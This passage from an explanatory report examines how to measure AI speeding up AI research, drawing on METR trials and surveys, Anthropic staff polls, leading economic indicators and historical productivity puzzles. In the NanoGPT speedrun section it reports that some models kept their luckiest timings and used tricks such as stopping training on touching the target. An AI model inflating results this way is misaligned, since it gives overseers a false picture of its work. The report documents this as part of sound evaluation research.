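Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If uplift rose from one to four over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it covers only labor. If we use Kwa's 2.83 and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead, each point raised research effort by 3.6%.

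The threshold is uncertain too. Some estimates put algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed it, but the 3.6% estimate would not. Both estimates are also averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the effect of model capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

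## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

Inferring researcher uplift from code counts requires a chain of assumptions. An experiment can measure AI's effect more directly, because it compares work done with AI to similar work done without it. A trend lacks this comparison, so if a team finishes 30% more tasks this year than last, the cause may be AI, better hires or easier tasks. In a randomized trial, chance determines whether someone may use AI for a given task. Easy tasks and good days are then equally likely to fall in either group, and their effects roughly cancel out over enough tasks.

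### METR's trial in early 2025

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 developers working on their own open-source projects. Fortune reports that they had an average of five years' experience. METR paid them $150 an hour. Developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, so they could not reserve easier tasks for one condition. They then recorded how long each task took.

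METR (2026) found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Experts had predicted that AI would speed the work up by nearly 40%, and the developers estimated afterward that it had cut task time by about 20%.

The slowdown is only just distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is much stronger, because their own estimate is about five standard errors from the measured effect.

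METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools are generally useless, though its other research had recently found that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Developers who know their code very well also have less to gain from help than most people do. Tools are now much stronger than those in the trial, so the 19% figure is out of date. The trial is still useful as evidence that experienced people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work by 40 percentage points.

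### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers both estimates unreliable. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

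If developers hold back such tasks, the trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial finds a saving of 10%.

Unfinished tasks probably bias the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers abandon the slowest tasks, the average recorded time without AI falls.

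Agents also make time hard to record, because people often work on something else while an agent runs. Some developers also wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, so the recorded times didn't always cover the same amount of work.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers, though only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the trial, which limits the bias. An AI company would find this trial even harder to run, since almost all of its research staff use AI heavily.

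The change between the trials is easier to establish than the effect in the second trial. The original group's 19% slowdown and the returning developers' 18% saving differ by a little over two standard errors, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the change. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, at a third of their earlier pay. METR believes AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, and bases this mainly on what participants said in interviews.

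### Other designs

METR is considering several replacements. More people might accept random assignment in a short, intensive experiment with higher pay. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the tasks would be less like their real work.

METR could also assign each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. Developers couldn't hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. The results would also be less precise, because developers differ in speed and would no longer be compared with themselves. If the average time per task varied between developers by about half, the 95% interval with 57 developers in two groups would extend roughly 26 percentage points to either side, however many tasks each person did.

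Other plans avoid assigning anyone to work without AI. METR intends to keep testing agents on their own and to observe how developers use them. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the test that Epoch AI adapted for its Codex study, took the observational approach. It calls its estimated time savings a "soft upper bound" and says the true productivity gain is substantially lower. Running several agents at once may have contributed to the largest savings.

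In May 2026 METR noted that, apart from its own two trials, most of the relevant experiments dated from 2024 or earlier. A company could run a newer one without taking AI away from anybody by giving a new internal model to a random half of its teams two weeks before the rest. Few people would object, because everyone would keep the old model. The experiment would measure only the gain over the old model, but gains from successive releases multiply, so a speedup of 1.2 followed by one of 1.25 makes 1.5. However, teams share code and help one another, so some of the benefit would reach the teams that were still waiting.

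### What people report

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover a whole job instead of selected tasks. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students.

METR asked about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how long people's tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. METR expected this to overstate the benefit, because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing.

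Three further questions asked about value:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR was surprised that the first and third questions gave different results. Someone who says a month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it. These inconsistent answers are a reason not to read much into the difference between 1.4 and 2.

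The sample is also far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. About 70% of participants received payments, which averaged $200.

Anthropic polled 130 staff on Slack about their productivity with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI at all. It reports that answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about a fourfold gain. The company says it takes this figure seriously and that it fits its own experience with the model, but cautions that a gain on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same factor. The Mythos Preview system card doesn't give the question's exact wording, so readers can't tell whether staff were thinking of the speed of their work or its value.

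In an earlier survey, the August 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked staff how Claude affected their productivity and offered bands such as getting 40–60% more done in the same time. It reported an average gain of 50%. Todd gives a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Survey | People | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 | Extra work done in the same time, in bands | 1.5 times |
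| Anthropic on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Productivity gain | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | Productivity compared with no AI | Geometric mean about 4 times |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 | Value of work | Medians of 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 | Speed on tasks | Median 3 times |

The sample, the answer format and the type of average all changed across Anthropic's three results, so the sharp acceleration they appear to show may partly reflect those changes. Todd calculates that the last step alone corresponds to about 16-fold growth a year. The February figures are especially sensitive to single answers. One of the 16 people reported an eightfold gain, and without that answer, the mean falls from 2.5 to about 2.2.

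### Replacing an entry-level researcher

Anthropic also asked 18 staff members whether Mythos Preview could take over the job of an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software and tools around the model. Respondents said its weaknesses included managing a vague, week-long task, understanding the organization's priorities, and checking its own work. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with respondents, as they had for the previous model.

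Even in a random sample of 18, one positive answer would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 27%.

The earlier discussion with respondents complicates any comparison of the two models. In the survey about Opus 4.6, five of 16 people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely within three months". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, adds that one of the five never answered the question directly.

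Initial answers give the fairer comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because Anthropic held follow-up discussions only about Opus 4.6. Those answers show no increase, with five of 16 for Opus 4.6 and about five of 18 for Mythos Preview. Todd instead compares the answers about Mythos Preview with the zero for Opus 4.6 after the discussions, which makes the new model look like a clear advance.

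METR found other faults in the Opus 4.6 survey. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to help rule out a dangerous level of capability, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for a chance below 1%. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

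Anthropic later released a longer survey about Mythos Preview with the Opus 4.7 system card. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz reads it as showing that most respondents didn't expect a full replacement for a junior researcher within three months, and that they were almost evenly divided on whether the model could handle vague week-long tasks by then.

### How far to discount self-reports

The 2025 trial gives the best reason to discount what people say about their own productivity, but it doesn't determine how large the discount should be. The developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they thought, which was also an error of 39 percentage points of the time without AI. Applying the error in these two ways to recent survey answers gives very different results:

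| Reported speed-up | Corrected by the same ratio | Corrected by the same number of points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

Todd favors a steep discount. Anthropic's poll was informal, and Todd thinks its respondents were disproportionately heavy AI users. Todd also cites Greenblatt's estimate that the true gain in labor productivity was about 1.6 times. This estimate matches the last row of the table, but Greenblatt reached it by judgment, partly from conversations with Anthropic employees.

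METR's survey contains some further evidence that respondents exaggerated. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them better calibrated or too cautious, or their work may be different.

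The first argument against steeply discounting survey estimates is that there is little data on how large their error is. METR knows of only one study that collected estimates and measurements from the same people on the same metric, its own trial with 16 developers and early-2025 tools. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant surveys are from 2025 or later and most of the experiments used older tools, so some of the difference is real improvement in AI. The follow-up trial can't settle the matter, because its measurements were probably too low. METR doesn't think averages as high as those in its survey are implausible.

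It seems reasonable to discount the fourfold figure, though not by a precise amount. The figure came from an informal poll, and METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may think of the time saved on the tasks they now do with AI, which would exaggerate the gain. METR suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about the people they work with. These observers see the whole team's output and may be less attached to the answer.

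### The expenditure horizon

Another approach compares what agents can achieve alone with what the same money would buy in human work. METR's measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent make equal progress on a problem. The agent is better value on smaller budgets because it finds the easy improvements cheaply, but it runs out of ideas sooner, so people are better value on larger ones.

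METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the record time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total and reduced training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1% reduction. METR also had an AI judge estimate the hours behind every record. The judge underestimated the interviewees' hours, so METR corrected for this and settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

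Six models then worked on the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 for computing and model use over five days. Whenever a model reported progress, METR reran its solution at least 40 times. The gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared because these models had kept their luckiest timings. Without the reruns, METR would have credited all six models with improvements.

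The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made the code about 1.5% faster by the end of its run. At METR's rate, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were good enough to merge. Much of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the model touched the target.

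The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's $2,500 estimate for the price of human progress is probably too low. It leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on, and one interviewee spent around 500 additional hours during the year thinking and chatting about ideas. For comparison, METR estimates that all contributors together spent 1,650 hours on the speedrun over two years. Counting such background work would raise the estimate and lengthen the agents' horizons. A more efficient setup would also have reduced the agents' costs, 70% to 90% of which went on experiments.

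METR concludes that agents working alone had so far made little difference to progress on this problem. The method works best where progress is smooth and a single number measures it, which isn't true of much AI research. It also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how AI companies do most of their research. If agents no longer run out of ideas before people do, the two curves won't cross and the horizon will be undefined. METR would then compare the cost of each 1% directly.

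### Measuring the same thing twice

Detecting an acceleration requires a series of trials or surveys, because a single one estimates only the level of uplift. If two trials were each as precise as METR's estimate for its new developers, a 20% change in AI's effect on speed between them would typically reach two standard errors. If they were only as precise as the estimate for the ten returning developers, the change would have to be about 50%. A rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 on the tested tasks would therefore show up in trials with the larger group's precision, but probably not in trials with the smaller group's.

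That calculation assumes that people submit the same kinds of tasks both times. In the example with ten tasks, holding back two lowered the measured saving from 50% to 10%, far more than a normal year's change. METR expects this selection to get worse as AI improves. Trials without AI will also get more expensive, because working by hand will take longer and longer relative to working with AI.

A survey can cover more kinds of work than an experiment, and a steady exaggeration matters less when the survey is repeated over time. If people always report 1.5 times their true uplift, a rise from 2 to 3 in their answers still means their true uplift grew by 50%. But this only works if the exaggeration stays the same, and it could shrink as more people hear about the 2025 trial or grow with enthusiasm for a new model.

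METR's respondents put the value of AI to their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. They therefore expected its growth to slow from 54% in the first year to 25% in the second. However, all three figures came from one questionnaire, and people may remember the past as less productive than it was. METR wants to survey the same participants again and compare their forecasts with their later answers. Anthropic could learn more by asking the same 130 people the same question about each new model than by running another survey with a new design.

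## Indicators that move first

Trials and surveys can detect a speed-up only once researchers are working faster, so an earlier warning has to come from something that changes before their pace does. Economists have looked for early signs of recessions since the 1930s, and their record shows how such warnings fail.

Economists classify economic indicators by when they turn. Leading indicators tend to turn before the economy as a whole, coincident indicators turn with it, and lagging indicators turn later. Building permits lead because builders apply for fewer of them some months before construction falls. Industrial production is coincident. The average length of unemployment lags because it can keep rising after a recovery has started.

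### Building a leading index

Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the National Bureau of Economic Research published the first list of indicators in 1938, after the US Treasury asked them which signs would show that a slump was ending. They chose series that had turned consistently in past business cycles. The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1947 that this was measurement without theory. Without knowing why a series turns early, economists can't tell when it will stop doing so.

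In 1967 Geoffrey Moore and Julius Shiskin made the selection of indicators more systematic by scoring each series on criteria such as its economic importance, the quality of its statistics, the consistency of its timing, and how quickly new figures came out.

The Conference Board, a business research group, now publishes the main American leading index. *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2003) describes a version with ten components, including building permits, new orders, unemployment claims, stock prices and consumer expectations. The Conference Board calculates the index's monthly change by scaling the components to be equally volatile and adding up their changes. Without this scaling, stock prices would far outweigh the average workweek, another component, which barely moves. The index should turn before a coincident index of employment, income,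 sales and industrial production. Combining indicators helps because recessions have different causes, and no single series responds early to all of them.

Economists judge a leading index by its lead time, its misses and its false alarms, and improving one can worsen another. When the Conference Board revised the components of its leading index in 1996, the new list eliminated two past false signals, but the average warning before a downturn fell from 12 months to 9 across six recessions. With only six recessions to test against, even an index that caught all of them could have a true detection rate as low as 61% (one-sided 95% bound).

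An index can also produce a probability of recession. *Scoring the Leading Indicators* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1989) applied formal scoring rules to such probabilities. One simple rule averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise. If the economy is in recession 15% of the time, a forecaster who says 15% every month scores 0.1275. An index that scores higher is less accurate than this constant guess.

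### Revised data make the past look predictable

Government agencies revise economic figures for years, so a test of the leading index on today's data uses information that nobody had at the time. In 1991 Diebold and Rudebusch repeated the test with the figures available in each month. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim, the index didn't help to predict industrial production in this test, although the revised version did. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the index's publishers had used hindsight when replacing its components.

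McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked at the Conference Board, disputed part of this. They collected 407 monthly editions of the leading index and used 36 models to forecast growth in the coincident index from 1968 to 2002. Adding the revised leading index to a model reduced the mean squared error by 34% on average. Adding the index as first published reduced it by 8%, which made the typical error only about 4% smaller.

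The index therefore had some value in real time, but revised data made it look about four times as useful. Changes to the index's components can't fully explain the difference. When McGuckin and Ozyildirim kept the 1989 list of components fixed for 1989 to 1996, the revised index still reduced the error by 27% and the real-time one by 16%.

They could reproduce the negative result with Diebold and Rudebusch's own model, so the choice of model seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) adds that mixing real-time figures for the index with final figures for production obscures the index's predictive power. It finds that, with consistent data, the index did help predict growth in industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009.

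AI developers also revise their measures. Anthropic has revised past capability scores, and OpenAI has updated its method for estimating agents' success. To check later whether these figures gave early warning, people will need the figures as they stood on each date. Companies and outside researchers should archive every published version.

### Indicators picked for their past fit

Stock and Watson (1993) examined the failure of their own index in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*. They had chosen seven leading indicators from a list of 55, using data from 1959 to September 1988. From May 1989 they published a monthly probability that the United States would be in recession six months later.

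The index fitted the past very well. A recession followed in only 4 of the 251 months when it gave a probability below 25%, and no recession followed in 7 of the 32 months when it gave at least 75%.

The economy peaked in July 1990 and then entered a recession. With data through June, the index put the chance of recession at about 5% for each month from August to February. Its six-month-ahead recession probability never passed 14% that year, although it had reached 32% in March 1989 and no recession followed that reading. In August 1990 the model forecast annualized growth of 3.6% over the next six months, but activity fell at a rate of 7.3%.

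Stock and Watson traced the failure to their choice of indicators by changing one part of the method at a time. A different definition of recession hardly changed the probabilities, and a much simpler index that gave the same seven indicators equal weight did about as badly.

They also tested 45 indicators individually. Over 1962 to 1988, the two with the smallest errors were the gap between companies' and the government's short-term borrowing rates, and a measure based on long-term and short-term interest rates. In forecasts made from May to August 1990, those two had the largest errors of all 45. Recessions since 1969 had followed tight monetary policy, which both indicators captured. The 1990 recession came with a collapse in consumer and business confidence and the prospect of war in the Persian Gulf. An alternative index without interest rates had errors 38% larger than the main index's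 in the historical data but 31% smaller in mid-1990.

A few indicators, including building permits and consumer expectations, did give some warning. But choosing them in hindsight would repeat the mistake, and Stock and Watson acknowledge that the hard part is identifying the right ones beforehand. An analyst who now picks the AI measures that rose before Mythos Preview would be fitting an index to a single event.

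### Relations that change

Interest rates became useful predictors again in the 2001 recession. Stock and Watson's *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?* (2003) lists the gap between long-term and short-term rates among the few indicators that predicted slower growth.

A whole index can also go out of date. The 1989 list of components improved real-time forecasts from 1989 to 1996 but not over the full period from 1989 to 2002, so it must have made them worse after 1996. The 1996 list reduced forecast error by 12% over the full period. This is a reason to update an index, though the years after 1996 included only one recession.

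The Conference Board's index later gave a false alarm. It fell for almost two years from the spring of 2022, and the organization forecast a recession, but the economy kept growing and it dropped the warning in early 2024. One common explanation is that higher interest rates and weak manufacturing pulled down many of the index's components, while households kept spending on services and employers kept hiring.

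Relations between AI measures may be even less stable, because companies train models to do well on the tests that analysts watch, whereas builders don't apply for permits to improve an economic index. A benchmark that used to rise a few months before agents became useful may rise much earlier once developers target it, or rise without agents becoming more useful later.

### Sorting the AI measures

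An indicator leads or lags relative to some reference, which for economists is the business cycle. Here the natural reference is the pace of AI research, meaning how fast researchers find better ways to build models. The feedback loop makes indicators harder to classify, because a capability score measures both the result of past research and what agents can contribute to future research. The same score can therefore be a lagging indicator of past research and a leading indicator of future research.

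| Measure | Likely timing | Reason | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skills | Leads | Agents must be able to do a task before staff can rely on them for it | Scores may not carry over to real work |
| Permissions given to agents | May lead | A company has to let agents start training runs before they do so routinely | The rule may only confirm existing practice |
| Agent use and delegated success | Roughly coincident | They measure the work as it happens | Extra work may add little to research |
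| Research staffing | Lags | Companies can change people's duties before they change hiring | Funding and the job market also affect it |
| Scores of released models | Lag | Research comes before training, testing and release | A longer release delay can hide faster progress |

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the indicators that AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters recommended at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Three seemed both especially valuable and feasible to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, measurements of research progress such as compute efficiency, and researchers' own impressions.

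Three more indicators were especially valuable but harder to collect. Two are the abilities to handle "messy" tasks with vague goals and to learn new facts and skills on the job, both of which current tests measure poorly. The third is the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate to AI.

Toner and colleagues call tests potential leading indicators because capabilities come before adoption. They arrange research tasks on a ladder that runs from engineering through conducting experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. The time AI takes to climb the lower rungs may help predict when it will reach the top. But they knew of no benchmarks for the two highest rungs, and clear evidence of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation, which would leave the least warning for the change that matters most.

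They class all the signs from inside companies as trailing, including the sophistication of delegated tasks. These signs do trail AI capability, but delegation is closer to a coincident indicator of research speed, and could even lead it by a few months if results take time to arrive. Chan and colleagues likewise treat capability tests as leading and many of their other metrics as lagging. They warn that there may be much less time left to act by the time the lagging metrics look worrying.

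The case for treating permissions as a leading indicator is weaker. Chan and colleagues don't call their proposed permission lists a leading indicator, and they caution that formal rules may differ from practice. If a company changes its rules in June to let agents start large training runs, and the first runs begin in August, the rule change leads by two months. But if staff have been granting exceptions since March, the rule change lags behind practice. Comparing the dates of rule changes with agents' activity logs would show which is more common.

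Staffing can even move in the wrong direction at first. Chan and colleagues point out that human researchers may become more valuable as AI takes over the rest of the work, so headcount could rise until automation is nearly complete. Hiring also changes for reasons other than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the largest technology companies in 2023 but only about 7% by late 2025. Some of its forecasters attributed the drop to AI, and others to the wider economy.

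The scores of released models depend on how long companies wait before release, which is why Toner and colleagues also want companies to disclose the gap between their internal and public models. Suppose a company's internal progress has already doubled from 14 points a year to 28, and over the next year its release delay grows from two months to six. Because the delay grows by four months, the public sees only eight months of internal progress that year, or about 19 points, and the doubling looks like a speed-up of about a third.

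No takeoff has happened yet, so this order can't be tested against one. Researchers could check which measures moved before smaller changes, such as the faster rise in capability scores that began in 2024. That would identify measures that never lead, but it wouldn't show that the others would lead in a feedback loop, where the relationships between measures might change.

A single task that people still do might also hold back the loop. If agents do everything except set the direction of research, most measures of automation will already be near their maximum. Chan and colleagues note that automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

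New data may not settle the underlying disagreement either. Toner and colleagues found that participants who expected rapid progress saw AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a software problem that better tools would soon fix. Those who expected a plateau thought the growing list of automated tasks covered the easy ones, and that progress would stall on the harder ones. Each side could explain away evidence that seemed to favor the other. It would help if both sides wrote down beforehand which results would change their minds.

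### What forecasters would conclude from a test

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), a small pilot study, tried something similar. It asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a threefold acceleration was, and then how likely it would be if AI had achieved certain test results.

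The question was about effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power, using methods that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. A threefold acceleration meant effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

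| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that this result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The medians do converge, but almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Their median odds of an acceleration rose about 2.5-fold, while the experts' rose by 3%. For the median expert, success on month-long projects was hardly a leading indicator. With only eight experts, however, individual answers could have changed a lot without moving the median much.

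Experts and superforecasters both thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would reveal little, because many of them already expected it by 2027. A test result gives useful warning only if it is uncertain beforehand and more likely when an acceleration is coming. The experts would have given more weight to a panel of specialists agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. They thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical.

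METR treats the results as only suggestive. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and some may have understood the definitions differently. The answers also predate most of the agents that AI companies now use.

Forecasters may also misjudge when a test result will arrive. In a survey from late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models together had already solved 3. The forecast was still far too low, but on such a small test, solving a few more problems can look like years of progress.

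### The price of computing power

Most of these measures depend on what companies disclose. Todd suggests also watching the price of renting AI chips, which is public. If AI workers became as useful as people, companies would compete for the chips to run them, and the rental price would rise toward the value of the AI's work.

Todd's figures from the spring of 2026 suggest how far it could rise. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers. That is about 20 cents per worker-hour, compared with about $50 for a typical American office worker. Todd also estimates that all the world's chips could run only about 100 million such workers, too few to do all the useful work.

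The price of computing had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but then it rose 30% in four months. On the old trend, it would have fallen about 11% over those months, so it ended 46% above its expected level. Todd considered that this could be a temporary effect of popular coding agents, which could do an hour's work for 30 cents, compared with $30 for a person.

Prices are a useful signal because they are available quickly and because a company that wants to keep its research secret still has to compete for chips. Buyers also risk their own money, so they have a reason to judge AI's value carefully.

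But a price depends on supply as well as demand. Delays in building chips or data centers would raise it even if AI stopped improving. Rapid growth in supply could hold it down during an acceleration, and so could software that lets each chip do more work.

The larger problem is that most demand doesn't come from AI research. Anthropic's fast-growing customer business, for example, needs chips whether or not its researchers work any faster. A rise in the price is therefore better evidence of AI's growing value than of AI speeding up its own development. To connect the price to research, an analyst would need to know whether companies were moving chips from serving customers to running their own agents, and that information isn't public.

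Expectations can move the price too. Buyers who think powerful AI is near may reserve chips early, which could make the price a leading indicator, or a false alarm if they are wrong. Stock prices have a similar problem, as the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1966, because they sometimes fall when no recession follows. A rise that continued for years while the supply of chips grew quickly would be harder to dismiss, but by then other measures would probably have changed too.

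## How earlier technologies misled productivity statistics

For decades, economists have looked for the effects of new technologies in national productivity figures, and they have both underestimated and overestimated them. Electric motors and computers spread for years before measured productivity rose much. In the late 1990s, investors bet heavily on growth in internet traffic that wasn't happening.

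National figures measure productivity in two ways. Labor productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital combined. If a company buys more machines for each worker, labor productivity can rise while TFP stays the same.

### The Solow paradox

Solow (1987) wrote in *We'd better watch out*, in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American labor productivity grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and only 0.8% from 1988 to 1996, as personal computers filled offices.

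The first explanation that Triplett (1999) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* is that computers may have been too small a part of the economy. David cites estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993, when the stock of computer hardware grew 17% a year and software 15%. Hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and software 0.7%. Multiplying each growth rate by its income share and adding the results gives a contribution to growth of about 0.26 percentage points a year. David accepts that this explains why computers added little to growth, but it doesn't explain why TFP growth nearly stopped.

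Some of the puzzle came from how output was measured. Airlines' 24-hour telephone reservation desks were useful to customers, but measured output didn't include that benefit. In 1999, statisticians changed their methods, which raised measured output growth for 1987 to 1994 by 0.4 percentage points a year.

David thought much of the disappointment was real. People used personal computers to make better-looking reports and presentations, which did little to change how offices worked, and they spent time learning each new version of the software. He expected larger gains once organizations had rebuilt their work around computers, as factories had done with electricity.

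### Electric motors in old factories

Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories by 1899 and just over half by 1919. Yet for about three decades, manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

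The delay came largely from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Replacing a working plant rarely paid, so owners who bought electric motors often kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but did not change the factory's layout.

In the 1920s, cheaper power and favorable investment conditions made new plants worthwhile, and many of them had a separate motor for each machine. Without overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order materials moved. A change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

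The share of power from electric motors would have been a misleading proxy for this change, because it counted a motor on an old shaft the same as one in a redesigned plant. Automation shares at AI companies have a similar weakness if agents write the code but the rest of the work is organized as before.

David and Wright attribute the surge to both electricity and more expensive labor. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before, so employers had more reason to use labor efficiently. They found that productivity growth had sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so a few lucky inventions are unlikely to explain the surge.

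It is less clear how long a delay to expect from other technologies. Triplett objected that computer prices fell much faster than electricity prices, so computers should spread sooner. David replied that computer services became 7.9% cheaper a year from 1987 to 1993, not far from electricity's 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948. But electricity's price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, the period David used to compare the two at a similarly early stage, which seems to support Triplett. AI prices have fallen even faster, so a forty-year delay is a poor default assumption for AI.

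Economists study the dynamo because they know it eventually raised productivity, but David acknowledges that gains from a new technology are never assured. Anyone who attributes missing gains to a delay should say when they expect the gains to arrive, since otherwise no data could count against the explanation.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the idea of a delay into a model of measurement error, the productivity J-curve. To use a new technology well, companies have to retrain staff, redesign processes and write their own software. This work is an investment, but statisticians count little of it as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, because the figures include the hours spent on this work but omit most of what it produces. Later, when the investment raises output, measured productivity rises too much because the figures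 leave out most of the capital that helped produce the increase.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. Ten of them spend two years redesigning the company's processes instead of producing. In the third year they return to production, and each worker produces 10% more than before.

| Year | Workers on the redesign | Units produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign at cost |
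|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

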